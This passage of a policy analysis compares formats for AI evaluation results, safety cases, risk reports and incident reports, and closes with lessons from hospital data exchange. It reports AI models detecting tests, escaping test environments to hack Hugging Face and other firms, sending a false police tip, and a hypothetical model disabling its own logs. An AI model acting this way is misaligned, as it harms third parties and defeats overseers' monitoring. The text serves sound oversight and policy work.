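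The people who wrote these rules knew the models as well as anyone, and within a year they wanted to change all three. They were free to do that because the policy was their own. If the same rules had been law, staff would have had to choose between using the better test and complying with the law.

Formal standards bodies would take longer to correct such mistakes. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts, reports that ISO, one of the main international bodies, takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard. Its fast-track procedures are still slow compared with AI development and involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get their own text approved. The paper studied fairness in language models, so not all its findings will apply to hacking tests, but ISO's timetable would.

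A fixed form can also discourage companies from running better tests. Suppose a 2024 law had required every developer to report its model's score on a virology exam. A developer could have complied with a cheap multiple-choice test, and would have had less reason to pay for a study of whether the model helps novices in a real laboratory.

Finally, tests become less informative once models can detect them. If Heron and Plover both behave perfectly in a test of whether they sabotage their users, their makers will fill in identical forms, even if Heron behaved well only because it detected the test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives models' growing ability to "detect and manipulate testing" as a reason the company can't guarantee it will always meet its own safety recommendations. A test that the law fixes for years is especially vulnerable, because descriptions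 of it will end up in later models' training data, and by then lock-in will have made the form hard to replace.

The argument for waiting should be strongest for safety cases, because experts agree even less about what belongs in them than about how to run an evaluation.

### One small safety case

A safety case uses an argument to connect claims to evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "Heron can't break into a well-defended network". Evidence is a test result, a study or some other record. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

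Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations are common, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, claims are called goals, arguments are strategies and evidence is solutions. Each has its own shape, and there are other shapes for things like context. GSN is well established in defence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case that used it.

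Part of a case for Heron might contain these elements:

| Heron's case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Heron does not create an unacceptable risk of a major cyberattack | Claim | Goal |
| The case covers customers who use the company's website, with monitoring on, for one year | Part of the claim | Context |
| A customer could have Heron carry out the attack or could learn from Heron how to do it, so the case must rule out both | Argument | Strategy |
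| Heron can't break into a well-defended network by itself | Subclaim | Subgoal |
| The 30 hardest practice tasks are easier than real break-ins, so a model that fails them all would also fail in reality | Argument | Strategy |
| Heron solved none of the 30 | Evidence | Solution |
| Heron gives a novice little more help than an internet search | Subclaim | Subgoal, marked as undeveloped |

The last claim has no evidence yet. GSN has a symbol for such claims, so a reader can spot the gap much more easily than in a sixty-page essay.

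Plover's maker could draw the same tree for its own model, which also solved none of the 30 hardest tasks. But Heron made 300 attempts, ten at each task, while Plover made only 30. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, then after *n* failures and no successes the 95% upper bound on that chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is about 1% for Heron and 9.5% for Plover, so a box that says "solved none of the 30" is much stronger evidence about Heron than about Plover.

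Even 1% might be too high, because an intruder who could make a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have about a 63% chance of getting in at least once. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence rules out enough of the risk, and a company can follow either notation perfectly without answering that question.

### Templates and their critics

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have published a template for this kind of case. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE to show how a developer could argue that its model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presents this approach as a way to write part of a safety case, suitable for some models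 of the time.

Developers would already struggle to make the template's argument for Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, given their results on the institute's own hacking tasks. Buhl and colleagues expected this, and wrote that for more capable systems a developer would have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. AISI planned to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control, and its researchers and others have since published several. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates and sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types.

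Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think that much of this research uses the term "safety case" without following the method. They object that the hacking template bases its claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Heron's case would have the same fault without its fifth row, which explains why the test result supports the conclusion.

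They also object to safety cases that rely mainly on tests of a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. Their own example safety case, written in GSN, addresses the dangers of a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. It covers the developer's precautions during development, at release and afterwards.

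This is good evidence for waiting. A law that adopted the 2024 template would have made companies follow a method that some specialists consider faulty and that no longer suits the most capable models. But Feakins and colleagues want more standardisation in one respect. They suggest developing standards for particular AI hazards, equivalent to the international standard that carmakers can follow, which has graded levels of safety for parts of a vehicle.

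*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) questions whether safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers designed the method for mature systems, and it is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so a well-written one may give false reassurance.

### Risk reports as an alternative

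Developers have begun to publish something similar to a safety case. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to write an "affirmative case" once its models could automate enough AI research, identifying the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and explaining how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had, and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy and introduced regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models.

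A Risk Report describes what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then assesses the overall risk. Like a safety case, it contains reasoning as well as results. But a safety case supports a yes-or-no decision about one system, whereas in a Risk Report Anthropic explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The new policy recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety, but Anthropic won't promise to meet that standard if its rivals don't. The policy also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two companies could both publish what they consider a strong argument, and readers would have no agreed way to compare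 them.

The first Risk Report was 104 pages long and organised by type of catastrophe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the report, criticises it for leaving out some risks and proposes a "Risks Not Considered" section, in which the company would explain each omission, sometimes in only a sentence or two.

In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) prefers risk reports because people who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to stop looking for signs that it isn't. He also expects companies that can't make a good case to make a bad one and carry on. His ideal report would collect all the important evidence, including incidents and interviews with staff, and outside experts would review it. The report wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk.

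Greenblatt also sets out the best argument against his view. Evidence about powerful AI will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. A company writing a safety case would then conclude that it can't show its model is safe, which is a reason to stop, but in a risk report it would conclude that nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like permission to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a weak safety case would make anyone act. He suggests including a safety case in the risk report so that reviewers can criticise it.

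The choice between these documents affects what a common form should contain. If a regulator had required safety cases by law in 2024, that would have settled this dispute before it had properly started.

### Industries where regulators demand safety cases

The AI laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require a safety case by name. The EU's model report comes closest, because a developer that follows the Code of Practice must justify its decision to go ahead. It could do this with a full safety case or in ordinary prose.

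Britain requires safety cases by name in some industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government introduced the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Buhl and colleagues explain that safety cases emerged as an alternative to detailed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had led people to question whether following such rules made companies think about the safety of the whole system. This history supports the case for waiting, since regulators in these industries moved away from telling companies exactly what to do. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, although there is little empirical evidence that they do.

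Giving companies more freedom didn't prevent bureaucracy. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change*, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. Different inspectors also reach different conclusions about the same installation. After decades of experience with flexible safety cases, the forum wants a little less flexibility. It recommends standardised methods of assessment, partly so that a regulator doesn't have to learn each company's method before judging its case.

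The worst failure of a safety case was probably in defence. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, summarised its findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to the original manufacturers, who charged several hundred thousand pounds. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

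Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety". He found that military safety cases tended to follow the same mechanical format, and that secretarial staff at consulting firms had prepared some of them. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. He also warned that elaborate GSN and CAE diagrams can make people overconfident, and recalled drawings that were yards long. At an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, a former railway inspector had similarly complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice.

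Nimrod shows that a company can fill in a form without making anything safer. But some simple facts would have helped the officials at that presentation, such as the share of risks still open and whether anyone who flew or repaired the aircraft had contributed to the safety case. A compulsory front page with those two entries would at least have made the gaps hard to miss, though it might not have saved the aircraft, because the contractor could have filled it in carelessly or the officials could have ignored it.

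Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable when used properly. He recommended short ones, written in-house with help from front-line staff. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", for much the same reason that Greenblatt prefers risk reports. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases.

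### Fix the fields and date the versions

People who don't want to wait can accept most of this and still ask for a short form now. They would standardize some definitions, require a few fields, and let developers choose their tests and arguments. Each edition of the form would have a date and version number.

For a hacking test, the fields could be the same basic facts that a disclosure law could require, such as the number of attempts. For a safety case or a risk report, they could include:

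- the systems and uses that the document covers
- how much risk the developer accepts
- the main claims, and where to find the evidence for each
- any claims that still lack evidence
- risks that the developer left out, and why
- events that would make the conclusion invalid
- who reviewed the document, and when

A developer could complete this list whether its safety case is a GSN diagram, a CAE diagram or a hundred pages of prose. Heron's maker would have to state that its case fails if monitoring is turned off. A reader who learned that Heron had turned off its own logs would then know to ask for a new case.

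Anthropic's review of its first year also supports this approach. The company recorded in an internal report that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best answer. If a public field for the number of attempts had been compulsory, outsiders would have learned this too, and staff could still have replaced the placeholder tasks or taken three extra days.

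Version numbers help when a definition stops working. Suppose version 1 of the form has a field for the number of attempts, and then developers build agents that restart themselves when they get stuck. Heron's maker counts each restart as an attempt, but Plover's maker doesn't. Version 2 could define an attempt as a fresh run started by the tester and add a separate field for restarts. Old records would keep their version 1 label, so readers would know not to compare their figures directly with the new ones. Anthropic already manages its own policy this way. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, each with a date and a changelog entry.

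Frequent changes to a format can interrupt trends in the data, and developers have to update their software each time. The minimum fields also can't show whether a model recognised that it was being tested, though a later version could include a field for whether the testers had looked for signs of this.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* goes further, proposing that AI companies agree now on shared methods for running open benchmarks and publish the results in a joint report that all of them sign. If a benchmark became useless, the companies could drop it without waiting for a legislature, so the speed of change is a weaker objection to this plan than to a statutory test. The companies would still have to agree, and Plover's maker would probably refuse.

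The case for waiting applies to some layers of a format much more than to others.

| Layer | How far the case for waiting applies | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Partly | Some terms will need revision, but readers can work with a dated definition |
| Required fields | Hardly at all for facts about a test, more for judgements such as severity | Developers already know the facts, but they don't yet agree on how to make the judgements |
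| Data structure | Hardly at all | Software can convert old records if they contain the facts |
| Method of measurement | Strongly | Tests go out of date, and models learn to recognise them |
| Route of submission | Not at all | A developer can send its records to the same office whichever tests it runs |

Roberts and Ziosi would similarly have formal standards bodies write general rules and procedures for well-established problems, and leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations. Anthropic is the company most associated with the argument for delay, but its 2025 proposal also included minimum standards for transparency, which would start out light and change as experts agreed on better practices.

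Nobody has said how settled testing methods would have to be before the waiting ends, and the methods may be changing just as quickly in 2028. Meanwhile, developers will retire models and staff will move on. If nobody recorded how many attempts a model had in a 2026 test, it may be impossible to find out later.

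## Whether today's rules record the same incident in the same way

An incident can't be rerun like a test when someone doubts the result, so the records that companies make at the time matter more. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is useful for comparing the rules on those records because both companies involved published accounts of it and several sets of rules could apply.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities and had deliberately reduced their safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models left the test environment, reached the open internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems, taking tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. Five days later, OpenAI said the models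 were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".

Each company chose what to put in its account. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published a 23-page report, with contributions from OpenAI, and that OpenAI added seven bullet points to an earlier post. OpenAI published its full technical report later.

### Which definitions cover the break-in

Most of the rules are new. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required anyone to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. The table covers the EU and American rules and the OECD's framework.

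| Rules | Did the break-in count? | Whom the developer tells | Deadline | Form | Did the rules apply in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Arguable | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | None required | Yes, but the AI Office couldn't yet fine anyone |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days | Voluntary template | Yes, for companies that had signed |
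| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Four items | Yes |
| New York's and Illinois's acts | Probably not | State authorities | 72 hours | Four items in New York | No, both start in January 2027 |
| OECD framework | At least as a hazard | Nobody | None | 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory | Yes, but voluntary |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Yes, as a control incident | Affected parties, the government and the public, all voluntarily | None in law | Root-cause analysis and after-action report | No, published in October 2026 |

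Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complains that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and a website that hosts AI models isn't critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property, and lawyers could dispute whether a compromised server qualifies.

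The Code of Practice is clearer, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable events. After its first report, a company that has signed the Code must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Kodama and Chen. OpenAI had signed the Code, and it notified the AI Office.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Reporting may have depended on circumstances that other incidents might not share. OpenAI had apparently already released one of the models, which weakens its claim to the research exemption. It had also signed the Code, and so had promised to report within five days. Meta, which disclosed a similar breakout days later, had not signed and had made no such promise. If OpenAI's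 models had only sent strangers false information, there would have been no cybersecurity breach.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, cites the same piece for the view that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the break-in. Both readings can be right if the Act's text excludes the break-in but the Commission's guidance includes it. Fischer and Presta note that the guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding.

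OpenAI hasn't treated every incident the same way. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on a later discovery, the "RubyGems" incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, but contact by phone or in a meeting doesn't leave a record that anyone can compare with the Hugging Face report.

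California's law has four kinds of critical safety incident:

- a death or injury that results from losing control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls

SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far short of both thresholds. Among the incidents the law lists, it came closest to deception by a model. The law excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion may not have applied. However, a model can leave a test environment without deceiving anyone, and to count, the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

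Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials decided the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold. The breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards didn't trigger the law either. If an event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

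New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition. If the break-in happened again in January 2027, OpenAI probably wouldn't have to report it. If a report were required, OpenAI would have 72 hours to file it instead of 15 days. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

Under the OECD's definitions, the break-in is an incident if the damage to Hugging Face counts as harm to property, and a hazard if it doesn't.

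### A definition that fits, three months late

The break-in fits best under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), whose category of control incidents covers uninstructed actions during testing as well as in use. OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The break-in still counts as uninstructed because the definition depends on the particular action and the intended scope of the task.

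The incident would probably have been a near-miss if the models had found a way out but a monitored gateway had stopped them. If an outsider had used a planted instruction to trick the models into attacking Hugging Face, the agencies wouldn't have treated it primarily as a control incident, even if the damage had been similar.

The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. The July break-in was both. OpenAI would report it as a control incident and Hugging Face as a cybersecurity incident, so an analyst who combined the two sets of reports could count it twice unless the records shared an identifier.

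The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require developers to report a narrower range of incidents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill covers only a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction and loss of control, and only when they happen outside "structured testing". The sponsors named the break-in as an example of the danger, but their bill would probably exclude it, perhaps because the draft dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

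### Three dates for one event

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done without instructions during testing. In May and August, a model had filed the 20 incomplete visa applications described earlier. A model had also sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the tip was sent in July, and Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

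No American state would have required a report of the false tip, but if one had, whether the report was on time would have depended on when the deadline started. A 15-day limit that ran from the event would have expired by mid-August, before Anthropic knew about the tip. California's limit runs from discovery, and under a similar rule a notice in early October would have been on time, even though the police had held the tip since July. Anthropic might have missed a 72-hour limit from discovery, depending on the exact days.

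A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company that checks its logs once a quarter more time after an incident to report it than one that checks every night, and a company that never checks has no deadline. Starting at discovery is still fair, because nobody can report what they don't know. A report needs separate entries for when the event happened, when the company detected it and when the company told the people affected. California's four items include only "the date" of the incident.

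Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A two-stage form like the EU Code's would have removed the reason to wait, and a designated address would have given the company a proper place to send its report.

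When a reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, it is sometimes unclear whose discovery counts. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test that an outside laboratory was running, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A rule could set the deadline from when the laboratory noticed or from when Google did.

### Counting incidents by developer

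Anthropic's disclosures show how much a ranking of developers by number of safety incidents would depend on the counting rules. The visa applications could count as one incident or 20, and a Claude model's attacks on three organisations in a separate episode could count as one or three. With the false tip, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 24 control incidents, but under California's definition it is probably zero.

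Incident counts also depend on which date a table uses. A table for July to September would include the police tip if it went by the date of the event or of its detection, but not if it went by the date of notice. A developer's summer incidents could therefore be counted in the autumn figures.

A bigger problem is that developers count only what they detect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said their models escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people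 to read. The number of reported incidents therefore depends partly on how good those monitors are.

Suppose Heron escapes from its tests 20 times in a year, and its maker catches and reports 16 of the escapes. Plover escapes 60 times, and its maker catches and reports 6. In the published figures, Heron looks almost three times as dangerous as Plover, even though Plover escaped three times as often. Penalising developers for each incident they report would also give Heron's maker a reason to look less carefully.

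A few extra fields would help with this problem, which a common definition wouldn't fix. One would record who found the incident (the developer, the victim or a journalist), since a company that hears about most of its incidents from outsiders probably misses many others. Others would record how many agents the developer had run and for how long, since ten escapes in a thousand runs are much more worrying than ten in a million. Neither California's four items nor the EU Code's list includes the number of runs.

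Regulators can also compile their own figures. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Office presented a survey of recent developments, including incidents, to the forum that advises it on the AI Act. Anyone compiling such a survey has to decide whether to count 20 visa applications as one incident or several.

### Wider duties and better forms

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief on these problems, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that the public learned of recent incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. Some of its seven recommendations would require developers to do more, and others would work only if developers all kept the same kind of record.

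| GovAI's recommendation | Does it need a wider legal duty? | Does it need a common form? |
|---|---|---|
| Report near-misses | Yes | Yes, or the counts mean little |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Yes | No |
| Investigate serious events independently | Yes | No |
| Identify more reliably which agent was responsible | Yes | Yes |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Yes | Yes |
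| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | No, it needs legal protection | No |
| Make developers plan repairs and share lessons | Yes | Only for sharing |

Covering training and internal use is the simplest of these changes. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Officials had found the break-in below the reporting threshold, so that extension alone wouldn't have made it reportable. OpenAI's proposal therefore also describes a new kind of incident, in which a model's conduct could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise confidential information.

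The proposal would cover the Hugging Face incident but probably not the visa applications or the false tip, because anybody can submit a form or a tip without getting past a security control. It would therefore include the kind of incident that has embarrassed several companies, but leave out stranger behaviour from which researchers might learn more.

California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

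Developers need both a duty to report near-misses and a common form for reporting them. Near-misses are valuable to record because they are more common than incidents and show which safeguards are close to failing. But if a developer's agents test the limits of their environment thousands of times a month, separate reports would overwhelm a small state office. A quarterly count, with full reports on the most serious cases, would be more manageable. The count would be useful only if companies used the same definition of a near-miss. The federal definition leaves a lot to each company's judgement, so one might log every blocked connection and another only the attempts that got past the first safeguard.

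The need to preserve evidence is the strongest argument for a common form, because a later investigator can fill in a missing summary but can't recreate a deleted log. Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events because it had kept the data. Companies that have signed the EU Code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that helps only if they recorded the right things. The three US agencies call for tamper-resistant logs, and NIST lists evidence collection among its areas for future work. A short rule could require developers to keep the agent's instructions, its timestamped actions, the model version and any monitor alerts.

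Better attribution would have helped in July. For the five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's, any public tally of incidents by developer would have had to list the break-in under "unknown", and the entry might never have changed if OpenAI hadn't come forward.

A safe harbour limits the legal risk a company takes by reporting an incident. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission already says reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That offers limited protection, because a plaintiff can still use the facts in the report. Stronger protection would make companies more candid, but it could also shield careless ones. A reasonable compromise would protect the early report and leave the company liable for the harm. A reporting form can't provide this protection, but without it companies may fill in even a good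 form as vaguely as possible.

Independent investigation mostly requires a duty on companies to allow it, because a company that controls the scope can leave out the worst questions, whichever template the investigators use. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and GovAI accepts that the voluntary inquiries into recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

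### The White House task force

The US government has moved quickly on AI incidents but hasn't yet produced a reporting form. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord committing them to four layers of controls and audits. In October, the new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

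The task force didn't say which law created that obligation, and Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. The day after the meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices that set up channels for reports, but the practices are voluntary.

According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), the task force was still discussing standards for developers on 12 November, as well as ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Reports from these victims would be useful but wouldn't show why a model left its test. No form or deadline for developers had emerged by then. Congress was also close to letting the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse. That law protects companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats, and is the closest US equivalent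 to the safe harbour that GovAI wants to try.

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has the most experience of collecting such reports, but it isn't on the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) relays experts' warnings that the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA. In November the agency expanded its cyber incident form with detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The rule that would make reporting compulsory for critical infrastructure was still awaiting White House review, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The form would suit Hugging Face, which has to describe an attack, better than OpenAI, which has to explain why its models carried one out.

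## Whether formats spread without a mandate, on the evidence of health data

With no federal form for AI incidents yet, some people hope that developers will settle on common formats on their own. American hospitals had more than a decade to do something similar. Many used a common standard for electronic messages in the 1990s, long before the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and then banned them from obstructing the exchange of records.

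### A popular standard with optional fields

Health Level Seven (HL7) is a private non-profit body that writes standards for exchanging medical data. Version 2 of its messaging standard defines the messages that computer systems send each other about events such as a patient's admission or a finished blood test. According to *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, Version 2 became the world's most popular healthcare messaging standard in the 1990s and early 2000s because it was light and flexible enough to suit hospitals, laboratories and pharmacies.

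Organisations used that flexibility to fill in different optional fields and choose different sets of values, so engineers had to do a lot of custom work to connect two systems that both followed the standard. Suppose one laboratory reports a patient's blood sugar and uses an optional field to say the patient had fasted, while another leaves the field blank. Both messages are valid, but a doctor can't interpret the second number properly, just as a reader can't interpret Plover's score without knowing how many attempts it had.

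Custom work also grows faster than the number of hospitals. If every pair of hospitals needs its own connection, ten hospitals need 45, and an eleventh adds ten more. If they all used the standard in the same way, each hospital would build only one.

HL7's version 3 was much stricter than version 2, but few organisations adopted it, because its data models were inflexible and hard to learn. Without a mandate, hospitals chose version 2, which let them differ in how they used it. *Every Eval Ever* faced the same trade-off between strictness and adoption with AI test results.

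Hospitals could exchange some records even before the government intervened. American Medical News' *More hospitals sharing electronic health data than in 2008* (2013) reports a federal study of about 2,800 hospitals, in which nearly six in ten exchanged information with outside doctors and hospitals in 2012. That was 41% more than in 2008, so the 2008 share must have been about four in ten. Only 9.4% of hospitals had electronic health records that year, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. A hospital could evidently send out a laboratory result without keeping the patient's whole record on a computer.

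Hospitals also exchanged only limited information. *Health Information Exchange among U.S. Hospitals Continues to Grow*, a follow-up from the federal health IT office (ONC), reports that 57% of hospitals shared laboratory results with outsiders. Only 42% shared summaries of a patient's care and 37% shared medication histories, the two types of record a doctor would probably want most when meeting a new patient.

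### Paying hospitals to adopt the software

The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt certified electronic records and use them in ways the government considered meaningful. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion. Office-based providers received another $16.2 billion. The agency that runs Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, also penalised some providers that didn't take part, according to *Barriers to Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

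A subsidy can compel a company that never receives it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which ran the software certification programme, has always called certification voluntary. But hospitals needed certified software to get the subsidy, so a software company that refused certification would have lost most of its customers.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested whether the payments worked by comparing 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015. The figures below show the yearly percentage-point rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records (University of Michigan, *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*, 2017).

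| | Before the payments | After they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

Adoption also sped up among hospitals that weren't eligible for the payments, so something else must have encouraged it too. Subtracting their change from that of the eligible hospitals gives an estimate of the payments' effect, 7.8 percentage points a year, or about 39% of eligible hospitals over the five years from 2011 to 2015.

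The estimate depends on the two groups being comparable, and they weren't very similar. The programme paid acute-care hospitals, so the ineligible ones were probably different kinds of institution, and they had hardly begun to adopt electronic records when the payments started. New technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so the eligible hospitals might have pulled further ahead anyway. But the payments may also have helped ineligible hospitals by giving software companies a reason to improve their products, which would make the estimate too low. The payments almost certainly made a large difference, but some hospitals were adopting electronic records before 2011, so Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* goes too far when it summarises the study as finding that adoption would not have happened without the money.

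The incentives were also expensive. HITECH had to pay every hospital that qualified, an average of about $5 million each, whereas nobody pays a fine if everyone complies. Some of the money went to hospitals that would have bought the software anyway. Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues had warned about this in *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*. They argued that electronic records are worth much more when most hospitals have them and can connect, so the programme had to bring in new adopters as well as reward existing ones.

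### Why adoption ran ahead of exchange

By 2015, 83.8% of hospitals had electronic records. ONC's *Electronic Health Information Exchange by Hospitals* (2026) gives the share of hospitals that did each of four things with them: send a summary of a patient's care to another organisation, receive one, find information held elsewhere, and integrate an outside summary into their own records.

| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
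|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 85% | 88% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Receive | 65% | 74% | 81% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| Find | 52% | 61% | 75% | 80% | 84% | 94% |
| Integrate | 38% | 53% | 71% | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| All four | 26% | 41% | 55% | 62% | 70% | 76% |

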